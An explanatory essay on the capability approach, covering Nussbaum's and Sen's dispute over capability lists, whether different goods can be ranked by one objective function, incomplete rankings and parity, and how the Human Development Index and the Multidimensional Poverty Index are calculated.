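A choice can be tragic even when it is easy to say which option is worse. In Aeschylus' play *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles chooses to fight and kill his brother, when the alternative is the destruction of the whole city. Nussbaum thinks the killing is a horrible wrong, but that the alternative is clearly worse. She uses the example to correct Sen, who takes tragic conflicts as evidence that some alternatives cannot be ranked.

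A country can still set priorities, such as starting with primary education for all if it cannot yet afford secondary education for everyone. Nussbaum also adopts the ideas of "fertile functioning", which tends to promote other capabilities, and "corrosive disadvantage", which damages them, from the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit. She illustrates both with Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who left a violent husband. The violence had harmed her health, friendships and ability to plan. A loan from a women's organisation later helped her earn a living, stay away from her husband and take part in politics.

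Vasanti had depended on a loan from her brothers, who could have demanded the money back or turned her out of the house. Wolff and De-Shalit would say that she had capabilities then but lacked "capability security". A government with limited funds might start with credit for women or protection from violence because of their effects on other capabilities, but people who have to wait for those other capabilities still have a claim to them.

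### Sen's case against a final list

Sen accepts naming important capabilities, and he named some himself in his 1979 lecture. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) objects to a single list that theorists draw up in advance for every society and for all time.

One of his reasons is that lists serve different purposes. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, points out that measuring poverty, measuring human rights and measuring human development each require a different selection of capabilities and different weights. A relief agency in a famine can reasonably concentrate on whether people can get food, but that focus would be too narrow for a constitution.

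Sen also expects people's understanding to improve, so he opposes treating any one list as permanent, which he likens to putting up a "mausoleum". Nussbaum herself points out that for many centuries people did not recognise a woman's right to refuse her husband sex as a crucial part of bodily integrity. A list fixed in 1800 would probably have left it out.

His third reason is democratic, since he thinks citizens should help decide which capabilities to include, why, and how much weight each one gets. If officials judge everyone's advantage by income, they give priority to whatever markets happen to price highly, and nobody has had to defend those weights. Sen wants the valuation to be open so that people can challenge it.

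Sen also denies that capabilities cover everything that matters. With equal medical care, women tend to live longer than men, so someone who cared only about equalising the capability to live long could argue for giving men more care. Sen thinks this would treat women unfairly, even if it made lifespans more equal. He also imagines Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to. She does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom. Even a perfect list of capabilities would therefore need rules about fair treatment alongside it.

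### Nussbaum's reply and Robeyns's criteria

Nussbaum answers that a theory of justice has to specify what people are entitled to. If it specifies only freedom, nobody can tell whether a given society is just. Freedoms also conflict. A factory's freedom to pollute reduces its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air, and rich donors' freedom to fund campaigns makes other people's votes count for less. A government that sets out to promote freedom has to decide which freedoms to protect.

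Nussbaum would let nations work out the details, but she does not think the case for educating girls depends on whether a particular country accepts it. Many traditions have denied women property and political rights. She extends Sen's point about adaptive preferences to argue that a society's existing opinions are also a bad guide to what it owes people.

Sen can reply that public reasoning, unlike a survey of opinions, requires participants to give reasons and listen to objections. But the reasoning will be worth little if women cannot attend or cannot read what the others have written. A country therefore has to secure some capabilities before it can hold the discussion Sen wants. This is a strong argument for putting education and political freedom on any list, but a much weaker one for including play or relations with other species.

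The economist and philosopher Ingrid Robeyns thinks that the two sides were partly arguing about different things. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017), she distinguishes the general capability approach from particular theories that use it. People apply the general approach to too many purposes for it to have one list of capabilities, but each theory or application must select its own. On her reading, Sen accepts this and wants the people affected by a policy to choose the capabilities. Nussbaum thinks that for basic justice a philosopher can defend one list for everyone. Byskov (2017), in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, argues that treating the selection as a contest between philosophy and democracy makes the approach harder to use.

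In *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, Robeyns (2003) rejected a definitive list of capabilities and proposed five criteria for making a list. Researchers should state their list openly and defend it. They should justify the method that produced it. The list should be as abstract or as specific as its purpose requires. If they want to measure something or propose a policy, they should first write their ideal list, then cut it down to what the data and the politics allow. Finally, the list should include everything important, and no entry should be reducible to another.

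Writing the ideal list first would especially help people who choose targets for software, because it leaves a record of what they thought important but could not measure. When Robeyns reviewed empirical studies of gender inequality in Western societies, she found women worse off than men on some dimensions and better off on a few others, so reaching a single verdict would have required weighting the dimensions.

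The criteria constrain the person making the list, but she still has to judge what is important. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* bluntly remarks that Robeyns and Nussbaum do much the same thing, each proposing a list to a highly educated audience, getting feedback and revising it. That seems a fair description of how they work. But Nussbaum claims more authority for her list, offering it as a standard for every government, while Robeyns ties hers to a particular inquiry.

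### Hitmen and people who whistle upside down

If a man buys a rifle, learns to shoot and meets people who will pay for a murder, in a town where the police rarely investigate, he gains a real opportunity to become a hitman. This opportunity fits the definition of a capability, so a theory that values capabilities has to explain why gaining it is not an improvement.

Nussbaum put the general problem to Sen at a conference in Bielefeld in 2001. By her account, he replied that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly, and compared it to male strength, which men can use to beat women. Nussbaum argued that some freedoms contain an injustice in their definition, such as the freedom to rape one's wife without penalty or an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. She thought it made little sense to call these good in themselves and bad only in use.

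Each of them is right about part of the hitman's situation. His ability to shoot straight is like strength, and he might have used it to compete in the Olympics. His opportunity to kill for money and go unpunished is unjust however he uses it. Whether an added capability is good therefore depends on how someone describes it, and a program would need that description before it could count capabilities.

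Sen can also say that his approach concerns lives people have *reason* to value, and that nobody has good reason to value murder for hire. But excluding the hitman this way depends on someone judging which reasons are good, and the public can judge badly. For example, Nussbaum wrote in 2003 that about half of the American states still did not treat forced sex within marriage as genuine rape.

Nussbaum's own theory handles the case more quickly, because her list excludes killing for money and includes bodily integrity, which protects the victims. She denies that a capability deserves support merely because human nature makes it possible. A child is not deprived of anything if her capacity for cruelty never develops. Whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head is harmless, but no one has a duty to teach it to her.

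People can misuse the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. A chemistry course can help one student to make medicines and another to make poison, so a country that secures all ten capabilities still needs criminal law. But Nussbaum can explain why the course is worth providing and whistling lessons are not. A measure that counted attainable goals would count a hitman's new ability to poison people as a gain. If it also counted his victims' goals, the result would depend on how the designer weighed their losses against his gain.

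### Paternalism and cultural bias

Nussbaum argues that governments should secure capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. This is her main reply to the objection that a list of what makes a life worthy of dignity may seem to tell people how to live. For example, the Amish, a Christian group in North America, believe it is wrong to take part in politics. Compulsory voting would violate their beliefs, but Nussbaum thinks they can accept a right to vote that they never use. She adds that a short list leaves people plenty of room to value other things. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, Nussbaum (2015) also claims that real opportunities encourage people to hope for more, which is a reason to offer options that few people currently ask for.

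Nussbaum allows exceptions to the principle that governments should leave people free to choose whether to use their capabilities. Governments may make children go to school, because adults need what they learn there. They also may not make respectful treatment optional, for example by giving citizens a penny and humiliating anyone who keeps it instead of handing it back to buy respect. The philosopher Richard Arneson would go further and let governments push people into healthy habits. Nussbaum says she and Sen both reject this because they value choice.

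This answers much of the charge, but the list is not neutral between ways of life. Nussbaum says that a woman who believes in the seclusion of women can support these opportunities for all women and make little use of them herself. But her daughters will have them too, and some may leave the community. Nussbaum accepts this, since she respects authoritarian communities only if their members have basic opportunities and a way out. A parent who thinks leaving is a disaster will reasonably feel the theory favors other ways of life over their own.

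Critics charge that Nussbaum, a Western philosopher, presents Western values as universal. She replies that people in every culture ask what they are able to do, and that she keeps the entries on her list abstract so that countries can interpret them differently. She accepts, for example, that Germany may restrict speech in ways that would be wrong in the United States. She treats the list as a basis for persuasion, and would allow sanctions or military force only for the gravest crimes. She also argues that respect for different cultures requires firm protection for freedom of religion, speech and association, all of which are on the list. Robeyns notes that Nussbaum at first defended the ten capabilities as essential to a human life and later moved towards a liberal justification, which requires less agreement.

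Nussbaum's method of justification is harder to defend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* explains that she tests theories against people's intuitions about a dignified life and looks for further support in their "informed desires". She sets aside untested intuitions and desires she considers corrupt. The philosopher Alison Jaggar criticises her for paying too little attention to unequal power. The criticism is understandable, because somebody has to decide whose desires are informed, and a professor is more likely to have that power than a village woman. Nussbaum can reply that women's movements around the world already make many of the demands on her list. This supports the list, but it doesn't show what people who disagree would say if they had an equal voice.

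Software designers can acquire the same power without noticing. Suppose a city commissions a program to divide its budget in a way that increases residents' capabilities. Nussbaum would have the city include all ten capabilities on her list and set a threshold for each. Sen would have the residents discuss which capabilities to include and how much each should count. Either way, people have to make a moral and political decision before the program can compute anything. The program might estimate how many more children would learn to read if the city moved money from parks to schools, but that estimate would not determine whether the city owes children somewhere to play. If the engineers include reading because they have test scores, and omit play because they have no data on it, they have made that decision without having to defend it to the children's parents.

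## Whether different goods can be placed in one order

Suppose the residents of a city agree that its budget program should promote health, schooling and freedom of movement. The program will still come across proposals that improve one of these and harm another. An objective function would choose between them by giving each proposal a number. One argument against any such number runs as follows:

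1. Capabilities differ in kind.
2. Goods that differ in kind have no common measure.
3. An objective function needs a common measure.
4. Therefore, no objective function can represent human capability.

Most people who use the capability approach accept the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robeyns counts pluralism about values as one of only two commitments that every capability theory needs, along with treating each person as an end. One could deny the premise by saying that health and schooling matter only because both produce something else, such as pleasure. But Sen doubts that even pleasure is a single quantity, since pleasures differ in how they feel and what causes them.

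The other two premises depend on what "common measure" means. Someone who says that health and schooling have no common measure could be making any of three claims:

- *No common unit.* Nothing measures both health and schooling in the way that grams measure both flour and sugar.
- *No complete ranking.* For some pairs of outcomes, neither is better and they are not equally good either.
- *No acceptable trade-off.* No gain in schooling, however large, makes up for a loss of health.

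People can often rank things that have no common unit. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) says that if he loved bananas and hated apples, he would happily take a banana without worrying about how to measure both in the same unit. In an earlier passage, quoted in Bellanca and Biggeri's *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas* (2013), he makes the same point about a harder choice, between a medical treatment and a trip abroad. The treatment and the trip have little in common, but a person who knows how ill she is may have no trouble deciding which matters more to her.

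People can also refuse to trade one good for another and still rank their options, as Nussbaum's account of tragic choices allows. A government could rank policies by health and use schooling only to break ties, much like the rules Bossert and his co-workers studied for sets of options. Economists call this a lexicographic order because a dictionary orders words the same way, letter by letter. It ranks every pair of policies, yet no amount of schooling compensates for worse health.

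### A complete ranking that no number can represent

Some complete rankings cannot be turned into an objective function that gives better outcomes higher numbers. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that a lexicographic order on two continuous dimensions is one such ranking.

Suppose that health and schooling can each take any value from 0 to 1, and that some function u gives higher numbers to outcomes that rank higher. For any level of health h, the outcome (h, 1) is better than (h, 0), because health is equal and schooling is better. So u(h, 1) is greater than u(h, 0), and some fraction lies between them. We can pick one such fraction for each level of health.

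Now take a higher level of health, k. Even with no schooling, (k, 0) ranks above (h, 1), so both numbers for k are greater than both numbers for h. The fraction picked for k is therefore greater than the one picked for h, which means that every level of health has its own fraction. But there are not enough fractions, because all fractions can be listed as first, second, third and so on, while Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every point on a line. The function u therefore cannot exist.

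This matters less for a computer than in theory, because the scores used in practice come in steps. If health and schooling each run from 0 to 100 in whole points, the formula 101 × health + schooling reproduces the lexicographic order exactly. A program can also compare two outcomes directly without giving either a number, as it does when it sorts names alphabetically.

The stronger objection to a lexicographic order is moral. A government that ranked health above education in this way would close every school to gain one point of health. Nussbaum's thresholds avoid this by giving a capability special urgency only up to a certain level. She also puts none of her ten entitlements ahead of all the others, so a designer who wanted a lexicographic order would have to supply the ranking.

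Goods that differ in kind may well have no common unit, but an objective function does not need one, since its numbers can record positions in a ranking. The argument against a single metric therefore fails as it stands, but it works better as an argument about rankings. Any objective function treats each pair of outcomes as ranked or tied. If some pairs of lives are neither, every objective function makes comparisons that nobody has good reason to accept. How serious this problem is depends on how many such pairs there are and whether a program can work without ranking them.

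### Dominance and agreement across weights

Some comparisons need no weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every dimension and better in at least one. As Sen notes, economists already use this reasoning in the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it gives someone more utility and nobody less. He objects to the principle's reliance on utility, but not to dominance. Once people have agreed which functionings matter, they can use dominance to compare the lives of the very rich and the very poor, or to judge a reform that improves everything on the list.

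Dominance requires that more of each item is never worse. Sen warns that it is hard to apply to things that people value in some cases and dislike in others. Looking after relatives may be an example, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the capability to care for others as sometimes rewarding and sometimes a burden.

Dominance also settles fewer comparisons as the list of capabilities gets longer. If scores on ten capabilities varied independently, one of two randomly chosen options would dominate the other only about once in 512 comparisons. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so dominance ranks more pairs than this, but a list as long as Nussbaum's will still leave many unranked.

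Sen's next step is to use weights without fixing them exactly. Suppose that two policies would give people these scores out of ten for health, schooling and freedom of movement:

A = (8, 4, 5)
B = (5, 8, 5)

Policy A scores 8 on health, 4 on schooling and 5 on freedom of movement, while policy B scores 5, 8 and 5. Neither dominates the other, because A is better on health and B is better on schooling. If the three goods have weights w1, w2 and w3, A's total minus B's is 3w1 − 4w2. A therefore ranks above B exactly when the weight on health is more than four-thirds of the weight on schooling. The weight on freedom of movement doesn't affect the ranking, because the two policies score the same on it.

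Suppose residents disagree about the weights, but every reasonable weighting gives health between 1.5 and 2.5 times the weight of schooling. A then ranks above B under all of these weightings. If the reasonable weightings instead range from equal weight to double weight for health, A ranks higher under some and B under others, so Sen would leave the pair unranked.

A third policy, C = (6, 5, 5), shows what the method adds to dominance. The table gives each policy's total with schooling weighted at 1. The totals leave out freedom of movement, which would add the same amount to all three.

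| Weight of health | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 15.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 24 | 20.5 | 20 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, since A has worse schooling than C and B has worse health. But C comes last for any weight between 1 and 2, so the residents can reject C without settling their disagreement about A and B.

As the range of weights narrows, the method ranks more pairs. Bellanca and Biggeri report Sen's finding that the ranking usually becomes complete well before the weights are exact. This happens because the order of each pair flips at a single weight, which in the table is 4/3 for A and B, 1/2 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. None of these lies between 1.5 and 2.5, so everyone whose weights fall in that range ranks the policies A, B, C, even if they disagree about how much health matters.

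A program that applies this method has to compare the totals for A and C at the same weight each time. For weights from 1 to 2, the total for A runs from 12 to 20 and the total for C from 11 to 17. A beats C at every weight, but a program that stored only the two ranges might leave the pair unranked because the ranges overlap.

The method can also accommodate disagreement about how to compare whole societies. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) studies incomplete rankings for problems such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. It builds on the idea of representing a ranking by several numerical functions and placing one outcome above another only if all the functions agree. A computer can calculate several totals almost as easily as one, so an incomplete ranking is precise enough to program.

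Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable. Sen would sometimes use a person's own values and sometimes the standards of her society, depending on the purpose. As evidence that shared standards exist, he cites *Poor Britain*, a 1985 book by Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley, whose survey found considerable agreement about which goods people need. But people who agree that everyone needs a warm home and a decent diet may still disagree about how much of one is worth how much of the other.

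Adding up weighted scores also assumes that a point of health is worth the same to someone with a score of 2 as to someone with a score of 8. Nussbaum's thresholds rule out this assumption, so a designer has to deal with disagreement about more than the weights.

### Two reasons for leaving a pair unranked

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen gave a fundamental reason and a pragmatic reason for accepting an incomplete ranking. The fundamental reason is that ideas such as well-being and inequality are ambiguous, so a complete ranking would be more precise than the ideas it is meant to express. The pragmatic reason is that people often have to act before they have settled every comparison, and can use the part of the ranking they agree on.

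Sen later distinguished similarly between "assertive" and "tentative" incompleteness. His example of the assertive kind is Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism in West Asia who can stop only one of two attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf concludes that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. His ranking would be only tentatively incomplete if he might still order the two outcomes with more information or more time to reflect.

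Many people will think that the thousand lives obviously matter more. They can accept Sen's logical point that a person can leave two options unranked and still answer whether each is at least as good as the other. Ashraf denies that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people, and he also denies that saving the people is at least as good as saving the city. His answers are consistent, and anyone who insists that one of the two claims must be true owes him a reason other than the convenience of a complete ranking.

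If the residents cannot rank a clinic against a school because they don't know how many patients the clinic would treat, the city should find out. But if they still cannot rank the two when they know all the relevant facts, another survey won't help them do so.

### Buridan's ass

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal if no available option is better. When a ranking is complete, every maximal option is also optimal. For the range of weights from 1 to 2, A and B are both maximal but neither is optimal. The ranking gives good reason for the program to reject C, but no reason to choose A over B or B over A.

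Sen illustrates the difference with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which to eat. In one version of the story, the donkey finds them equally good, so it would lose nothing by choosing either. Sen prefers a version in which one stack may well be better but the donkey cannot tell which. It cannot identify an optimal choice, but both stacks are maximal as far as it can judge. Starving is plainly worse than eating from either stack, so the donkey should go to one of them rather than hold out for an optimal choice.

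Bellanca and Biggeri think this makes hard choices look too easy. They describe another version, in which an exhausted donkey reaches a crossroads with oats in one direction and water in the other. It is so weak that it will die of thirst if it goes for the oats and of hunger if it goes for the water. They also discuss a mother whose twin daughters are equally talented musicians, but who can pay for only one to study. She could toss a coin, but she thinks that would be unjust and wants a reason for her decision.

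These cases show that maximality leaves part of the mother's problem unsolved, not that choosing a maximal option is a mistake. Paying for one twin is presumably better than paying for neither, and she can know this without ranking her daughters. But she also has to find a procedure that is fair to both girls, and the value of the two outcomes does not supply one. A city that has to choose between a clinic for one district and a school for another has the same problem.

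### Small improvements and parity

The small-improvement argument is a reply to the objection that A and B are unranked only because they are equally good, in which case a single number would represent them.

*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses the example of a student choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. She judges neither career better than the other. She then learns that the law firm will pay £500 a year more than she had thought, which makes the law career better than it was. If the two careers had been exactly equal before, law would now be better than music. But she finds the choice as hard as ever, so they were not equal.

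*Parity of Value* (2007) sets out an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang that applies the same reasoning to artists. Mozart is neither more nor less of a creative genius than Michelangelo. A slightly improved Mozart would be more of a genius than the real one, but would still not surpass Michelangelo. So Mozart and Michelangelo are not equal either.

Sen's method reproduces this pattern. If policy A improves to (8.1, 4, 5), it dominates its earlier version but remains unranked against B, because some weights from 1 to 2 still rank A higher and others rank B higher. A single number cannot reproduce the pattern, because if A and B have the same score, the slightest improvement to A puts A ahead.

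Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that cases like the student's do not come from ignorance about which career is better, and that the two items can still be compared. She says that they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. To argue that they are comparable, she first compares Michelangelo with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. Michelangelo is clearly the greater genius, so those two can be compared. She then imagines a series of composers from Talentlessi to Mozart, each slightly better than the last. Chang holds that such a small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo is comparable with every composer in the series, including Mozart.

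Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument resembles the puzzle about the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but repeating the step eventually leaves a single grain. The word "heap" is vague, and Elson thinks "comparable" is too. The objection is serious because an argument of the same form leads to the obviously false conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness and needs further support.

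*How It All Relates* argues instead that one of the three familiar relations (better, worse or equally good) holds even in the hard cases, although it may be indeterminate which one. If that is right, a complete ranking is not wrong in principle, but nothing about the two careers determines which of several rankings to use, so a designer who gives law 71 points and music 70 is still making a choice that the facts do not support.

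The dispute matters more to philosophers than to the designer. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, offers a proof that giving each item a range of values cannot represent parity, and she argues that parity has its own role in reasoning about what to do. For the designer, giving each of the student's careers a single precise score makes the comparison look more definite than it is, whether the careers are incomparable, on a par or vaguely ranked.

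### The objection that choices reveal a ranking

Some economists define preference by choice. On their view, a person who takes A when she could have had B ranks A at least as high as B. Anyone who faces a choice does something, even if she only walks away, so this definition appears to give her a complete ranking.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options. The student must accept one of her offers by Friday, and accepting it does not prove that she has ranked the two careers. Her preferences may also depend on how the choice comes about and on who makes it. She might be happy to become a lawyer but resent her parents making the decision for her.

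Behaviour can sometimes show that a ranking has gaps. Suppose the student has accepted the clarinet job and refuses to swap it for the law job with £500 added. Had she accepted the law job in the same circumstances, she would have refused to swap it for the clarinet job with £500 added. No complete and consistent ranking of the jobs fits both refusals. In such a ranking, the first refusal implies that the clarinet job is at least as good as the law job with £500 added, and so better than the law job alone. By the same reasoning, the second implies that the law job is better than the clarinet job.

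This test is inconclusive because people often become attached to what they already have. One has to ask the student for her reasons to find out whether she is attached to her job or sees no way to rank the two. A program that inferred her values only from her choices would record a ranking in either case.

### Trading down to a sure loss

Another objection is that a person who leaves some options unranked can lose out through a series of trades, each of which her ranking permits. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines this type of argument as one in which an agent who breaks a supposed rule of rationality, but is otherwise rational, may end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face.

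Suppose the student has the law job and is offered the clarinet job in exchange. She accepts, since neither is better. She is then offered the law job back at £500 less. This offer is also unranked against the clarinet job, so she accepts again. She now has a worse version of the job she started with. If the offers continue, her pay could keep falling until the law job was clearly worse than the clarinet job.

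Her ranking permits these trades but does not require them. She can protect herself by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. Under this rule, she may swap the law job for the clarinet job, but she must then turn down the law job at lower pay. She can follow the rule without ranking law against music.

Critics reply that she has completed her ranking in practice, since after the first trade she acts as though music were better than the poorer law job. They are partly right, because her later choices do become more definite. But another student with the same values could keep the law job and refuse a poorer music job, and neither student would have made a mistake. The rule makes each student's choices consistent over time without showing that either career is better.

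In a related case, someone prefers A to B and B to C, but has no ranking between A and C. Offered A or C, she takes C, pays a penny to exchange it for B, and pays another penny to exchange B for A. She ends up two pennies poorer than if she had chosen A at the start. If she knows what offers are coming, she can work backwards from the last one, see that taking C leads to this loss, and choose A immediately.

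Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, concludes that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive. They need only satisfy a weaker condition that rules out circles: if each option in a chain from A to C is at least as good as the next, C must not be better than A. The person in the last example meets this condition even though she does not rank A against C.

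People sometimes cite Dutch book theorems as further proof that rational agents must have complete preferences. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that these theorems restrict how strongly a person may believe things, not what she prefers. They can show that the student should not think it 80 per cent likely that the law firm will survive and also 80 per cent likely that it will fail, but they cannot show that she must rank law against music.

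A program that keeps no record of its past choices can still bring about a sure loss. Suppose that the city's program draws up a new plan every year. It replaces a clinic with a school, then the school with a slightly smaller clinic, then that clinic with a slightly smaller school. Each new plan is not worse than the one it replaces, yet the residents gradually lose both health care and education. To prevent this, the program would have to record the plans it had given up and reject any new plan that was worse than one of them.

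## Capability measures used by governments and health economists

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the best-known attempt to turn the capability approach into a number. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. The index gives each country a single score, so it ranks pairs of countries that Sen's own method would leave unranked. Sen helped devise it, although at first he saw little merit in the idea.

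### How Haq persuaded Sen

Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist and former finance minister, launched UNDP's yearly Human Development Reports. He wanted to end the dominance of gross national product (GNP), roughly the total income of a country's residents, as the measure of how well a country was doing. In a short essay in the *Human Development Report 1999*, Sen recalls his argument with Haq. The reports already had tables on many features of people's lives, and Sen asked why anyone would give prominence to a crude index that captured so little of them.

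Haq agreed that the index would be crude, but he thought that without it people would look respectfully at the tables and then go back to GNP when they needed a summary. He wanted a measure "of the same level of vulgarity as GNP", a single number that better reflected the social side of people's lives. Haq had hesitated too, according to the obituary Sen wrote for *The Independent* after Haq died in 1998.

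Sen came to agree with Haq that the Human Development Index was worth publishing, because it got readers interested in the more detailed tables published with it. This is a good defence of publishing a crude number, but it depends on readers going on to look at the tables. It doesn't apply to a computer that maximises the index, because the computer would ignore the other data.

### From an arithmetic to a geometric mean

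The index covers health, education and income. For each indicator, UNDP sets a minimum and a maximum, and measures how far a country has got from one to the other. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through the figures for Benin in 2023:

| Indicator | Benin | Minimum | Maximum | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 60.8 years | 20 | 85 | 0.628 |
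| Schooling a child can expect | 10.4 years | 0 | 18 | 0.578 |
| Average schooling of adults | 3.2 years | 0 | 15 | 0.213 |
| National income per head | $3,806 | $100 | $75,000 | 0.550 |

The income index uses logarithms, because UNDP assumes that each extra dollar expands people's capabilities less than the one before. Income above $75,000 adds nothing. The two schooling figures average to 0.396, and the HDI is the geometric mean of the three dimensions:

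HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3) = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

Until 2010 UNDP used the arithmetic mean, adding the scores for the three dimensions and dividing by three. A country that scores 0.9 on health, 0.9 on education and 0.3 on income has an arithmetic mean of 0.70, the same as a country that scores 0.7 on all three. Under the geometric mean, which UNDP has used since then, the unbalanced country scores about 0.62 and ranks lower.

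The new formula also gives governments more reason to work on their country's lowest score, because an improvement there raises the index most. Raising the country's income score from 0.3 to 0.4 adds about 0.06 to its index, while raising its health score from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.02. Under the old formula, each improvement would have added 0.03.

A surplus can still make up for a shortfall. If health and education both rise to 1, income can fall from 0.3 to 0.243 without changing the result. Nussbaum's thresholds would rule out this trade if 0.3 were the minimum. UNDP also still uses an arithmetic mean within education, so a year of schooling for children can make up for a fixed amount of schooling among adults. UNDP justifies this by saying that many poor countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get every child into school.

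### The price of a year of life

Any formula that combines income with life expectancy puts a price on life, because some increase in income will offset the loss of a year of life expectancy. Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's research department, worked out these prices and found them hard to defend. His paper *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* pointed out that the Human Development Reports had never explicitly discussed them.

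The price follows from the formula. For small changes, in a country with income per head y and life expectancy L, the geometric mean values an extra year of life at

y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20)

dollars of yearly income per head. An arithmetic mean with the same minimums and maximums would value it at y × ln(750) / 65. The table applies both formulas to Benin and to two invented countries.

| Country | Income per head | Life expectancy | Price, arithmetic mean | Price, geometric mean |
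|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, extremely poor | $110 | 50 | $11 | $0.35 |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $388 | $339 |
| Invented, rich | $70,000 | 82 | $7,100 | $7,400 |

In the Human Development Index, 35 cents of extra income makes up for the loss of a year of life in the poorest country. That country's income index is close to zero, so one more dollar raises it by almost a tenth, and the geometric mean responds to proportional changes. The switch to a geometric mean was meant to stop countries neglecting their weakest dimension, but it put a very low dollar value on a year of life where income was the weakest. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, concluded that the new index had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. He also found that the value it implied for extra schooling was many times what schooling adds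 to people's earnings.

The 35 cents comes from an extreme case. The price of a year of life is about 9 per cent of income in Benin and about 11 per cent in the rich country, so most of the gap between the two prices reflects the gap in income. But a program that used the index to divide an aid budget would still value a year of life in the rich country at more than twenty times the price of a year in Benin.

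The economist Francisco Rodríguez defended the index. According to Ravallion's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Rodríguez held that these trade-offs were irrelevant to the HDI and that calculating them was even "incorrect". Yet he agreed that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion thought this inconsistent, and he seems to be right, since constant trade-offs can be a fault only if trade-offs matter.

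A better reply is that UNDP describes each dimension of the HDI as a proxy for capabilities, so the formula weighs a year of life against what people can do with the income, not against the money itself. That makes the dollar figures less shocking, because a few hundred dollars make more difference to someone in Benin than to someone in a rich country. But UNDP would still have to explain why that much capability is worth a year of life.

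Ravallion proposed replacing the HDI with an index from a family devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* reports that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. The paper traces each fault to particular axioms and shows how to build an index without either fault. Such an index would still imply a monetary value for a year of life, though perhaps a more defensible one.

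### Counting people whose deprivations overlap

National averages also hide whether the same people suffer several deprivations at once. Suppose that in each of two countries half the people are undernourished and half never went to school. In the first country they are the same people, and in the second they are different people. The averages are identical, although half the people in the first country lack both food and schooling. UNDP also publishes a version of the HDI adjusted for inequality within each dimension, which lowered Nepal's 2023 score from 0.622 to 0.437. UNDP acknowledges that this version doesn't capture the overlap either, because the figures for health, schooling and income come from different sources.

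The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster designed a method that starts from individual households. UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre at Oxford University, have used it since 2010 for their global Multidimensional Poverty Index, or MPI. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of indicators and a deprivation cut-off for each. The MPI has ten. For example, a household is deprived in schooling if no member of the relevant age has completed six years.
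2. Give each indicator a weight. Health, education and standard of living have a third each. The two health indicators and the two education indicators therefore weigh 1/6 apiece, and the six for standard of living weigh 1/18 apiece.
3. Add up the weights of the indicators in which a household is deprived. The total is the deprivation score of everyone in it.
4. Apply the poverty cut-off. A person is poor if the score is at least 1/3.
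5. Multiply the incidence of poverty, H, by its intensity, A. H is the share of people who are poor, and A is the average score among the poor.

UNDP illustrates the method with four imaginary households.

| Household | People | Deprivations | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | A child has died; cooking fuel | 22.2% | No |
| 2 | 7 | A child has died; years of schooling; a child out of school; electricity; water; cooking fuel; assets | 72.2% | Yes |
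| 3 | 5 | Nutrition; electricity; sanitation; water; cooking fuel | 38.9% | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | A child has died; years of schooling; electricity; cooking fuel; assets | 50.0% | Yes |

Sixteen of the twenty people are poor, so H is 0.80. Their average score, A, is 56.3 per cent, and the MPI is 0.80 × 0.563 = 0.450. If household 4 lost its clean water, H would stay the same because its members were already poor, but A and the MPI would rise. A government that only counted poor people would miss this change.

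The poverty cut-off leaves some serious deprivations out of the index. Household 1 has lost a child in the past five years, but it adds nothing to the index because its score is below a third. UNDP classes the household's members only as vulnerable to poverty. Nussbaum holds that a shortfall in any one capability is an injustice, and a designer who agreed with her could lower the cut-off until a single deprivation was enough to count as poor. That would class far more people as poor and make the figures less useful for finding those who are worst off.

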